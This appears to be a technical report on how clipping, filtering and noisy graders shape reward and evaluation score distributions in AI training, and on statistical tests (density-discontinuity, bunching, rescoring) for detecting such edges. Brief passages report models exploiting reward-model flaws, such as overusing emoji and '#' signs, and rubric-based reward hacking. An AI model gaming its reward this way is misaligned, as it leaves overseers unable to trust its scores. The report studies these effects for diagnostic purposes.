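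Dong and colleagues rank responses within each prompt because their reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable. They also describe a variant that samples one response per prompt and keeps the top 1/K of the batch. That variant does produce a cutoff score in each batch, but the cutoff can change from batch to batch.

### What a noisy grader lets through

Samples can pass a filter because they are good or because the grader overrated them. Suppose a sample's true quality Q and the grading error E are independent standard normal variables, and the pipeline keeps the sample if its score S = Q + E exceeds 1. The variances add, so S has a standard deviation of √2. The threshold is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 standard deviations above the mean, and 24.0% of samples pass it.

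The mean of a normal variable above a threshold is its standard deviation times the density at the threshold divided by the share above it, both in standard units:

mean score of kept samples = √2 × φ(0.707) / (1 − Φ(0.707)) = 1.414 × 0.3107 / 0.2398 = 1.83

Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. Given only the total S, the best estimate of each is therefore S/2. Averaging over the kept samples gives

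mean true quality of kept samples = 1.83 / 2 = 0.92

The other half of the score is grading error. The kept samples are better than average, but 55% of them have a true quality below 1, and 12% are worse than the average unfiltered response. A stricter threshold improves the data while widening the gap between score and quality:

| Threshold | Share kept | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
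| 0 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 |

The noise also means that the true quality of the kept samples has no sharp cutoff. A response of quality q passes the threshold of 1 with probability Φ(q − 1), which is 16% at q = 0, 50% at q = 1 and 84% at q = 2. If a second grader with independent errors scored the kept samples, their average score would drop to 0.92 and the histogram would have no cutoff at 1. Rescoring them with the original reward model would reproduce the cutoff exactly if that model always gives the same text the same score.

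A grading error harms the trained model if the model can learn it. Random error makes the selection less efficient, but it contains no pattern to imitate. When Dong and colleagues added standard normal noise to their rewards, RAFT, choosing the best of 32, trained about as stably as before, while PPO converged much more slowly. Systematic error is more dangerous because the model can imitate it. One of their earlier reward models wrongly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the trained model soon used both throughout its text. They noticed the problem because the filtered data became less diverse, and they fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected samples.

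The translation results also suggest that some of the gain in score was reward model error. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to ordinary supervised training, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. A second round of generating data raised the reward further, but human ratings were higher after only one round.

A program that checks only the final answer also makes errors, because a model can reach the right answer by luck. CommonsenseQA, one of the tests in *STaR*, has five options per question. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it gets about 68% right, and about 12% of the explanations that pass the filter (0.08 / 0.68) come with a guessed answer. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that STaR's hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

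*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) changes the selection step to avoid keeping lucky guesses. It uses ReST, which it describes as common in post-training, to teach models when to answer and when to search for information. The method first identifies sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards. It then picks the best attempt that follows such a sequence. A strategy that succeeded once by chance is less likely to be selected, because the first step considers several attempts.

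### Why easy prompts dominate

Keeping only correct samples also changes the mix of prompts. With ten samples per prompt, an easy prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine examples on average, and a hard prompt that it solves 10% of the time contributes one. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, 90% of the training examples come from the easy half. A hard prompt has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of contributing nothing.

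GRPO doesn't have this imbalance between the two prompts, because the standard deviation that scales its update is 0.3 for both. RAFT also avoids it, because it keeps one response per prompt, even when all K responses are poor.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in MetaMathQA, a public training set made by filtering generated solutions to problems from MATH. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels was originally the largest. After filtering, 51.1% of its problems had no generated solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

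They tested two remedies. "Uniform" keeps sampling until each problem has 40 correct solutions. "Prop2Diff" makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem. The table compares both with ordinary filtering, using about 590,000 examples for each method. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

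| Model trained | Ordinary filtering | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained about three to five points, and the two stronger ones gained about one point or less. Tong and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. Prop2Diff also lowered every model's score on the easy GSM8K problems, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Gains of one point are hard to interpret without repeated runs. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, a recipe with a targeted mixture of solutions scored 42.9% on hard problems with one random seed and 37.0% with another.

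Harder problems need more sampling. Collecting 40 correct solutions takes about 44 attempts at a pass rate of 90%, 400 at 10% and 4,000 at 1%. Tong and colleagues therefore capped the number of attempts per problem. With a cap of 2,048, more than 90% of problems reached the Uniform target after about 5 million samples. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples for the same share of problems to reach its target. For problems that reach the cap before the target, the number of attempts needed is censored. They drew about 150 million samples for their final datasets, which took about 160 days on one A100 GPU.

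Adding only one solution for each problem that ordinary filtering had missed didn't noticeably improve results on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples.

Extra sampling on hard prompts can also collect more flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose 2% of flawed solutions do. If 90% of the solutions to a problem are sound, only 0.2% of those that pass the filter are flawed. If 10% are sound, 15% of those that pass are flawed (0.018 / 0.118). Methods that give hard problems more weight therefore have a greater need to check the reasoning itself.

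### Does the trained model show the edge?

Fine-tuning on the filtered data is much more likely to shift a model's scores smoothly upwards than to cut them off at the threshold. A sharp cutoff is possible in principle, because a model that matched the distribution of the filtered data perfectly would produce only responses that score above the threshold. But the model learns to predict tokens and doesn't calculate the score. If the threshold is 0.8, two translations that differ by one word may score 0.79 and 0.81, and the model would have to learn exactly which translations the reward model scores above 0.8, including for sentences it has never seen.

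The training loss only slightly penalizes a model for putting probability on responses below the filter's threshold. Suppose a model matches the filtered data except that it puts 12% of its probability on such responses. Its loss is higher by −ln(0.88) = 0.13 per response, or about 0.001 per token for a 100-token translation. An imperfect model can easily leave that much probability below the threshold. For example, if raw scores are standard normal, the threshold is 1, and the trained model can only produce normally distributed scores, the best fit has a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.45. About 12% of its scores fall below 1, and their density has no jump at the threshold.

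The published averages fit this expectation. In the German–English experiment by Gulcehre and colleagues, the average reward on new sentences rose from 70.9 to 77.8 out of 100 after four rounds of filtering, although the last threshold was 0.99, or 99 on this scale. An average of 77.8 means that at least 21% of the translations scored below 99, even if all of those scored zero. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the model's average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29 after repeated rounds. That is 57% of the way to 3.43, the average reward of the first best-of-32 selection at the standard sampling temperature.

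This evidence is indirect. The averages rule out a complete cut at the final threshold, but the score distribution could still have a small step there. Measuring it would require a histogram of the same grader's scores for new, unfiltered responses from the trained model.

A step in the trained model's score distribution is more plausible when one easily learned feature has a large effect on the score. Suppose the maximum score is 1, a missing citation lowers a response's score by 0.5, and the filter keeps scores above 0.7. A response without a citation can score at most 0.5, so every kept response has one, and the model can learn to include one almost every time. Scores below 0.5 may then become rarer, and a step could appear at 0.5 if many cited responses score just above it. Its position would depend on how much a citation affects the score, not on the filter's threshold.

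## How can a clipped or filtered score be recognised from the scores alone?

Counting scores can reveal a good deal about clipping and filtering, even without the code that produced the scores. Clipping leaves exact ties at the bound, and truncation leaves a range that ends too suddenly. A threshold in the middle of the scale is harder to study because scores continue on both sides of it. Economists have developed two kinds of method for this case, mostly for research on taxes, elections and school tests.

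### Counting ties and looking for an abrupt end

The first check is to count the scores that exactly equal the minimum and the maximum. In the normal example (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.20), a cap at 1 puts 668 of 10,000 scores at exactly 1, compared with 67 in the 0.01-wide bin just below. Without the cap, about 62 scores would fall between 1 and 1.01, and almost certainly none would equal exactly 1.

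Repeating the count with narrower bins helps, because a bin made ten times narrower loses about nine tenths of its scores if the density is smooth, while a point mass keeps all of its scores. In the example, the bin just below 1 falls from 67 scores to about 7, while the spike stays at 668. Saez used this method in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (1999) to look in US tax returns for people who had placed their income exactly where the tax rate rises. No spikes appeared as the bins shrank, so he concluded that hardly anyone controls their taxable income perfectly.

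Truncated scores have no ties at the bound, but they may stop abruptly instead of thinning out first. The highest of 10,000 raw scores in the example would usually be near 1.47, with wide gaps between the last few. If the last bin holds N scores and the density is fairly level, the probability that the next bin is empty by chance is roughly e⁻ᴺ. For N = 67, as after truncation at 1, that is practically zero, but for N = 3 it is 5%, so a sparse tail that ends a little early doesn't prove truncation. Comparing the number of scores with the number of items can also reveal missing scores. If 10,000 responses have only 9,332 scores, something removed 668 of them.

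Neither check identifies the step by itself, because a scale's natural maximum can leave the same traces.

### Testing for a jump in the density

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduced a test for thresholds with scores on both sides. McCrary designed it for studies that compare people just above and just below a threshold, such as an exam mark that decides who must attend summer school. The comparison may mislead if people can arrange to land on the side they prefer. If many do, the density of scores will usually jump at the threshold.

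The test starts with a histogram of narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold. It then fits a straight line to the heights of the bins on each side separately. Bins near the threshold count most, and bins further away than a distance h, the bandwidth, don't count at all. The heights of the two lines at the threshold are the estimated densities just below it (f₋) and just above it (f₊). The test uses the difference between their logarithms:

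θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

standard error of θ ≈ √( (4.8 / nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) )

Here n is the number of scores. θ is zero if the density is continuous, so an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is evidence of a jump at the usual 5% level.

Suppose the scores in the normal example have a pass mark of 0.8 and h is 0.1. The density at 0.8 is 1.76, which gives a standard error of 0.074. The density just above the mark must appear about 16% higher than the density just below it for the test to detect a jump. With 1,000 scores instead of 10,000, the difference must be about 58%, so the test can miss a lot of movement across the mark in a small evaluation.

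The formula assumes a density that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the threshold. If the bandwidth h is too wide, the method fits a straight line to a curve, and if it is too narrow, too few scores remain. McCrary's automatic rule chooses a smaller h where the density bends more sharply. He suggests halving this h before testing to reduce the bias from curvature, and prefers to use the rule as a guide alongside a plot. The bin width matters much less. He sets it at two standard deviations divided by √n, or 0.004 in the example, and finds that other widths give similar answers as long as h is more than about ten times the bin width.

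In simulations with 1,000 observations and no true jump, the test falsely detected a jump in roughly 4% to 7% of cases, close to the intended 5%. McCrary also applied the test to US votes. It found no jump at the threshold for winning in popular elections to the House of Representatives, where voters can hardly coordinate. It did find strong evidence of a jump in votes by the representatives themselves, who can make deals with each other.

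Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, removed the need for bins. Their method uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. The slope of this curve is the density, and they estimate it on each side of the threshold by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the curve there. They weight each slope by its side's share of the data, then divide the difference between the weighted slopes by the standard error of that difference to get the test statistic.

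The bandwidth is then the only setting that needs much thought. Cattaneo and colleagues estimate the bandwidth that minimises the mean squared error of the difference. This leaves enough bias to make the test report too many jumps, so they calculate the bandwidth for a quadratic polynomial and then run the test with a cubic one.

They applied the test to 2,804 US counties, using the poverty index that determined which of them got help applying for Head Start, a preschool programme. The test found no jump at the threshold (p = 0.25) with separate bandwidths on the two sides. This was expected, because federal officials had calculated the index from an earlier census and the counties could not have changed it. The new test used 972 counties near the threshold. McCrary's version, run on the same data, fitted its lines to only 48 bins, which can make a real jump harder to detect.

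### Why exact ties break these tests

Both tests treat the score as a continuous variable, and Cattaneo and colleagues also require a positive density at the threshold. A clip at 1 breaks both conditions. The cumulative curve jumps by 0.067 at 1, so it has no slope there, and the density above 1 is zero.

The software may return a number anyway. McCrary's version puts scores exactly at the threshold into the first bin above it, so all 668 clipped scores fall in one bin and the bins above it are empty. With bins of 0.004, the estimated density just above 1 is about 4 if the bandwidth h is 0.1 and about 7 if h is 0.05, compared with a real density of 0.65 just below. The estimate keeps growing as the bandwidth and bins shrink, because the method treats a point mass as a density. The test would correctly reject continuity, but its estimate of the jump is meaningless.

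Truncation creates the opposite problem. With no scores above 1, f₊ is zero and its logarithm doesn't exist.

Density tests are unsuitable at the end of a scale, where the number of tied scores and the empty range are better evidence. If scores are tied at a threshold in the middle of the scale, the analyst can report the number of ties, exclude them and run a density test on the remaining scores.

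### Measuring the excess and the missing scores

Bunching estimation measures how many scores are out of place around a threshold. Economists developed it for taxation, according to Kleven's review, *Bunching* (2016), and have since applied it to social insurance, education and prices. It uses people's responses to kinks, where the slope of an incentive changes, and notches, where the incentive itself jumps.

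The analyst sorts the scores into bins, excludes a window around the threshold, and fits a polynomial to the bin counts outside it. The polynomial's values inside the window estimate what the counts would have been without the threshold. If scores have moved up to reach a pass mark, then

excess mass = sum of (observed − fitted) over the bins just above the mark

missing mass = sum of (fitted − observed) over the bins just below it

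In the normal example, about 360 raw scores lie between 0.78 and 0.80, and about 343 between 0.80 and 0.82. Suppose 150 responses from the lower range end up spread evenly across the upper one. The counts become 210 and 493. If the polynomial recovers the original curve, the excess and the missing mass are both 150. A count of 343 normally varies by only about 19, so 150 extra scores are easy to detect.

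The excess below a limit and the missing mass above it don't always match. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied purchases by Colombian public bodies, which can use a faster and less competitive procedure below a legal limit. Using bins of 1% of the limit, they found 49,631 more purchases just below it than a smooth density would predict. This excess was 86% of purchases in the last 5% below the limit. The missing mass above the limit was only 44% of the excess for national bodies and 31% for territorial ones, so looking only for a gap there would have greatly understated the excess.

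The excluded window has to contain every score that moved. A window from 0.79 to 0.81 in the example would include only half of the extra scores, and the other half would distort the fitted curve. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, point out that simple theory predicts a sharp spike at a kink, whereas people's incomes spread out around it. Clipping software sets scores exactly to the bound, so the window for a suspected clip can be a single value. A wide window has a drawback, because the polynomial must then bridge a larger gap.

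A bunching package for the statistical language R, available from the CRAN archive, includes a plotting tool for exploring settings before making the estimate. The settings include the bin width, window size, polynomial degree and whether to allow for round numbers. Trying several reasonable combinations shows how much the estimate depends on them.

More data can't remove this dependence completely. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) proves that at a tax kink, two different strengths of response can produce exactly the same observed incomes if the hidden densities also differ, so the analyst has to assume how smooth the hidden density is. In the example with 150 moved scores, the equivalent assumption is that the original scores had no bump or dip between 0.78 and 0.82.

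### What each step leaves in a histogram

The table below lists what to expect when each main step acts alone. The figures come from the normal example, except in the row on gradual penalties, which uses the earlier example of 10,000 rewards under soft overlong punishment.

| Step | Signature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clip at an upper bound | Spike at the bound, nothing beyond it | 67 scores from 0.99 to just under 1, then 668 at exactly 1 |
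| Filter that drops high scores | Step down to zero, no spike, fewer scores than items | 67 scores in the last bin, none above, 668 missing |
| Gradual penalty | Ramp or low shelf of intermediate scores | 5,100 rewards at exactly 1 and 400 spread between 0 and 1 |
| Movement across a threshold | Deficit just below, excess just above | 210 scores from 0.78 to 0.80 and 493 from 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.05 | Regular heaps across the whole range | 964 scores at 0.75, 878 at 0.80 and 752 at 0.85 |

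The shape of a ramp depends on how many responses receive each size of penalty. The shelf in the example is flat only because the lengths were evenly spread, and a different mix of lengths would make it slope.

Rounding is easy to recognise because it produces heaps throughout the range of scores, including far from any bound. It can still hide a clip from someone who compares a heap with the empty space beside it. If the pipeline caps scores at 1 and then rounds them to the nearest 0.05, the heap at 0.95 holds 457 scores and the heap at 1 holds about 846, compared with about 325 without the cap. The heap at 1 is evidence of a clip because it is larger than the previous heap when the trend would make it smaller.

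In Colombia, buyers like round budget figures, which can create clusters near the legal threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño could distinguish these clusters from the excess caused by the threshold itself because the threshold rises every January with the minimum wage. The excess moved with the threshold, while the clusters at round numbers stayed where they were.

Missing items can also look like a pile-up. Saez found an irregularity in the distribution of incomes around the point where people start to owe income tax. Some people with lower incomes don't have to file a return, so their absence from the data could have created the same shape. He repeated the analysis with people who expected a refund and so had a reason to file even if they didn't have to. The shape was almost the same, which counts against truncation as the explanation. The same check is possible with AI scores if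 some items are known to be exempt from the filter.

### Where detection fails

Rubric scores often take too few values for a density to make sense. Suppose a rubric has six criteria, each passed independently with probability 0.7, and the pipeline caps the total at five. Then 42% of responses score five, 32% score four and 19% score three. An uncapped rubric with five criteria can produce 43%, 32% and 16% if the pass rate varies between prompts around an average of 82%. An analyst can't tell from the totals alone which of these rubrics produced them. *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent‐to‐treat effect for regression discontinuity* lists Frandsen's 2017 manipulation test for integer scores among the alternatives to McCrary's, but a test for an unusual count still needs an assumption about what count to expect.

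Averaging removes the spike that clipping creates at the cap. If the pipeline clips each score at 1 and then reports the average of two responses, the average equals 1 only when both scores are at the cap. In the normal example, this happens about 45 times in 10,000. With averages of eight responses, it almost never happens, and the averages form a smooth hump around 0.694 even though the cap lowered 6.7% of the individual scores.

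If a clipping bound moves during training, the clipped rewards can form a clear spike when scaled but none in raw units, as in the PPO code that divides rewards by a running scale.

Pooling scores from several pipelines weakens most signatures. If half of the 10,000 scores come from a pipeline that caps at 1 and half from one without a cap, about 334 scores are at exactly 1 and another 334 lie above it. The ties at 1 still reveal the clip, but a check that no scores lie beyond the bound would miss it. If the first pipeline instead drops scores above 1, the density roughly halves there, from 67 scores per bin to about 31. McCrary's test is useful in this case, since its expected estimate with h = 0.1 is more than four standard errors from zero. But if ten pipelines drop scores at ten different bounds, each step lowers the density by only about a tenth. At 1, that is less than one standard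 error, so the test would usually not detect it.

A cut can be undetectable if few raw scores lie beyond it. If the bound is 1.4 instead of 1, only about 2.3 of the 10,000 raw scores exceed it on average, and 10% of datasets would have none above 1.4 even without a filter. A clip is easier to detect here than a filter because it leaves at least two scores exactly tied at the maximum in about two thirds of datasets. Such a tie would be very unlikely without clipping if the scores are continuous and the file keeps enough digits.

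Confidence intervals for the share of clipped scores are also unreliable when few scores are clipped. Huang shows that the usual interval shrinks to the single value zero when no observation lands exactly on the threshold. With an expected 2.3 clipped scores, this would happen in 10% of datasets, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the true share at least that often. An exact calculation avoids this error. If none of 10,000 scores lies at the threshold, it gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the true share, at 95% confidence.

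Density tests can also miss manipulation that moves scores across the cutoff in both directions. McCrary gives the example of teachers who lower the marks of students they think would benefit from summer school and raise the marks of those they think it would harm. If the two groups are equally large, the teachers change who passes without changing the density.

The tests also assume that the analyst knows which threshold to test. Someone who tries 100 thresholds at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the score distribution is smooth. A threshold named in the documentation, such as a pass mark, is a much better candidate than the most suspicious bin in the histogram.

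### Use on AI scores

No published work seems to apply density-discontinuity tests or bunching estimation to AI rewards or evaluation scores, although a search for something this specific can easily miss papers. Anagol and colleagues cite several studies that used bunching methods on school test scores, for both students and teachers, so the kind of data probably doesn't explain the lack of AI examples.

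*AgentLens* (2026) scores 1,815 attempts by software engineering agents for the quality of their work, and plots the scores of successful and failed attempts with a threshold at 46.4. The number of failed attempts drops sharply above this threshold. But the threshold was chosen on a pilot set to separate successes from failures, so a drop there would be expected even without clipping. The study also applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to a related score. The significant result (p = 0.0017) indicates that the two distributions differ somewhere, which can happen without a jump in either of them.

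*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, tests how its results change with the pass mark. A run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part of its rubric. Of 1,463 runs, 31.72% pass. If the overall mark were 75%, 53.86% would pass, and if it were 95%, 7.38% would. The ranking of the systems changes much less than these pass rates.

The three pass rates allow a crude check for a pile-up at the pass mark. Among runs that meet the minimum for each part, about 324 score between 75% and 85%, and about 356 score between 85% and 95%. The difference between two such counts would vary by about 26 by chance, so 32 extra runs above the mark are unremarkable. Bands ten points wide could hide a sharp jump at 85%, so a proper test would need the individual scores.

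## How can one tell a pipeline's edge from one the model was trained towards?

If 326 of 1,000 scores equal exactly 100, the scoring code may have lowered higher scores to 100, the grader's scale may end there, or the model may have learned to collect 100 points and stop. All three can produce the same histogram, so counting ties can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires changing one part of the system and checking whether the spike at 100 changes, which takes access to the outputs, the code or another model.

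Language models used as judges are a further cause, because they tend to give many responses the same high rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate pairs of responses, one response at a time. Their figures imply that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same rating in 42.5% of pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and in 27% on a scale of 1 to 10.

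### Five tests

The table gives the result to expect if only one mechanism is at work.

| Test | Cap in the scoring code | Top of the grader's scale | Behaviour learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs with the bound moved | Spike moves with the bound | Spike stays | Spike stays |
| Look at the raw scores | Spike disappears | Spike stays | Spike stays |
| Score human answers, or a model never trained on this reward | Spike appears if enough answers score that high | Spike appears if enough answers score that high | No spike |
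| Use a second grader that has no threshold | Spike disappears | Spike disappears | Scores may still cluster |
| Compare checkpoints from before and after training | Spike grows as the model improves | Spike grows as the model improves | Spike appears only during training |

Moving the bound works because the outputs stay fixed and only the scoring changes. If a spike moves from 100 to 110 along with the cap, it must come from the scoring code. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, makes this fairly easy because it can rescore a saved log, and by default it keeps the new scores alongside the old ones, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. Users can change the scorer, its arguments or the metric, according to UK AISI's *inspect score*. Testing a new token limit takes more work because the limit acts while the model is writing, so it requires generating new responses.

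Unlike rescoring at one new bound, raw scores show how far each response exceeded the original bound. But neither test can distinguish a spike the model learned from one caused by the top of the grader's scale, since both would remain in either test. Telling them apart requires scoring answers from another source. If a rubric ends at 100 points, good answers written by people will pile up at 100 too.

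If the scores still cluster when a second grader scores the same outputs, the outputs probably do have something in common. If the cluster disappears, that doesn't show that the pipeline created it, because the two graders may simply disagree. For example, suppose 326 responses score exactly 100 with the first grader, and the second grader's totals differ from the first's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The second grader's most common total will then include only about 26 of those responses.

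The second grader can be the same judge with a finer scale. Girrbach and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives one response a 10% chance of a 7, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9, the score is 8.2. A second response with the chances of a 7 and a 9 swapped scores 7.8, although both would usually get an 8. Averaging breaks ties between whole-number ratings, but scores can still crowd together near the top of the scale.

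A spike caused by a cap can also grow during training, so growth across checkpoints doesn't show which kind of edge it is. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the share at the cap rose from 6.7% to 31% as the model improved. The raw scores at each checkpoint are more informative, since many will be above the edge if the model has improved in the ordinary way, but few will be if it has learned to stop there. All checkpoints also need the same version of the scoring code, because a change to the code could look like a change in the model.

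### An invented example

In an invented example, a program grades incident reports written by a model, awarding up to 100 points plus up to 20 bonus points. Of 1,000 recorded scores, 37 are 99, 326 are exactly 100 and none is higher. The developers had used 100 as the pass mark in training. Either the evaluation code caps every total at 100, or it has no cap and the model learned to stop once it had earned 100 points.

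Suppose that in the first case the raw totals are roughly normal, with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that in both cases a model never trained on this reward has a mean of 90 and the same standard deviation.

| Test on 1,000 reports | If the code caps totals at 100 | If the model learned to stop at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore with a cap of 110 | 35 at 100, 217 from 101 to 109, 74 at 110 | 326 at 100, none above |
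| Look at the raw totals | 35 at 100, 291 above | 326 at 100, none above |
| Put the untrained model through the original pipeline | 171 at 100, none above | 24 at 100, 147 above |

If rescoring leaves 35 reports at 100 and puts 74 at 110, the code caused the spike, and the raw totals will show how far above 110 those 74 reports were.

The untrained model's scores matter more if rescoring leaves all 326 reports at 100. The scale goes up to 120 on paper, but the bonus criteria might almost never apply to these reports, which would make 100 the practical maximum. If 147 of the untrained model's totals are above 100, then 100 can't be the practical maximum.

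The cap may also explain only part of the cluster at 100. If 150 raw totals are exactly 100 and 176 are higher, the cap accounts for the 176. The other 150 are still about four times the 37 at 99, so the cap can't be the only cause.

### When a cap changes behaviour

A cap used in training can change the model without leaving any spike in its raw scores. Suppose a model trains on min(r, c), where r is the raw reward and c the cap. Once a response scores above c, raising its score further earns nothing. If the raw scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average capped reward rises with μ at the rate

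Φ((c − μ) / σ)

which is the share of responses still below the cap. With a cap of 5 and σ = 1, the incentive to raise the mean is half its uncapped strength when the mean is 5. It falls to 0.16 at a mean of 6 and to 0.02 at 7. If a KL penalty costs 0.10 for each further point, the mean settles at about 6.28, with 10% of responses below the cap.

The average capped reward also rises when σ falls, because high scores no longer make up for low ones. Training therefore favours consistent scores, and the raw scores may gather in a hump just above the cap. The clip determined where that hump is, so an analyst who sees the spike at 5 disappear in the raw scores would be wrong to conclude that the clip only affected the records.

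Detecting this effect requires changing the bound used in training and comparing the raw scores of the resulting models. Fu and colleagues did this in their reward-ceiling experiments, but they plotted averages. Their curves show that the ceiling changed the model's behaviour, but not whether individual scores gathered near it.

A limit on length can have the same double effect. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with a reward of zero for any answer that didn't appear within 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, then tested them with a limit of 32,768. One model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 5,914 tokens per response before this training and 3,429 after training with the 2,000-token limit, so its responses stayed shorter even when the limit was raised. But the trained model still averaged 5,528 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, so its responses don't simply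 stop at 2,000. The training prompts also stated the limit, which may explain part of the reduction.

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model towards a target score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained PPO, a method from Moskovitz and colleagues. The developer first finds the reward beyond which an independent evaluation score starts to fall, then trains the model until its reward reaches that value. The constraint applies to the average reward, so individual scores can spread widely around the target.

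### Published uses

No published study seems to have moved a cap, recovered raw scores or scored an untrained model to explain a spike in AI scores. The case for those tests rests on reasoning about what a cap can change. The closest precedent is a debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of each token as an example of a measure that improves smoothly while exact-match accuracy jumps.

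*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a metric that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold will jump even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. For example, if the threshold is 0.80, a rise from 0.79 to 0.80 moves the metric from 0 to 1.

Changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with two continuous measures: the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its predicted probabilities. With all three measures, performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the jump on those tests. These studies concern jumps along a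 curve of model size or training progress, not spikes in a histogram, but they use the same method of changing the measurement while keeping the models fixed.

Checking one grader against a second dates back to at least 2022, when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described experiments in which a "gold" reward model took the place of human judgment. Policies were trained against a separate proxy reward model, and the gap between the two models' scores measured how far the proxy overstated the improvement.

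To compare checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judge models grade responses every 25 training steps, using the same rubrics as the training grader. With the weaker of two training graders, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts.

That panel would have reproduced any limit built into the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to a grader without a threshold in another test, where judges compared the two models' responses both with and without a rubric. The judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Both this study and the one with the gold reward model tested for reward hacking, not for the cause of a spike.

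### Where the tests fail

Rescoring gives a clear result only if the grader gives the same text the same score each time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judge models three times each with identical prompts and settings. On pairs of conversations, the most consistent judge reached the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, the most consistent judges matched their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

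If a quarter of the responses get a different score on a second call to the judge, a spike of 326 responses loses about 80 even if the bound stays the same. The safest approach is to keep the judge's original decisions and redo only the arithmetic. If that isn't possible, regrading once with the old bound shows how much the scores change between calls.

Turning off random sampling makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it slightly reduced their agreement with human labels in a test on summaries. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

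Averages vary much less than individual scores. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a judge model graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A noisy judge may therefore be good enough to compare two models' averages but too noisy to show whether a spike has moved.

An untrained model may also score too low to reach the bound. If the untrained model in the invented example had a mean score of 60, it would score 100 or more about 4 times in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 reports would then show no spike, whether or not the pipeline capped scores. A stronger model from another developer might reach the bound, but its training may have used a similar reward. Human answers avoid that problem, though people may write shorter reports that earn fewer points.

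If a training filter discards responses before logging them, nobody can rescore them later. If the checkpoint still exists, the developer can turn the filter off and sample new responses to the same prompts, which can show whether the filter caused the edge. By contrast, UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that excludes samples from the metrics of a finished log, which seems to leave the responses in the file for a later check.

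## How much of what was lost at a bound can be recovered?

The answer depends on what the pipeline kept.

| Loss | What the data still contain | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Capped scores | How many scores lie at the bound | Tobit likelihood |
| Dropped scores | Only the scores inside the range | Truncated likelihood |
| Stopped runs | How long each run lasted | Kaplan–Meier estimator |
| Any of these, if the number affected is known | The limits of each missing value | Worst-case range |

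### Capped scores

The standard method for capped scores comes from economics. Tobin's *Estimation of relationships for limited dependent variables* (1958) analysed household spending on durable goods, which can't be negative. Some households spent nothing, so the data had many zeros. Amemiya's *Tobit Models* (1982), a survey of the methods that followed, shows that an ordinary least-squares line fitted to such data is biased whether the analyst includes the zeros or leaves them out.

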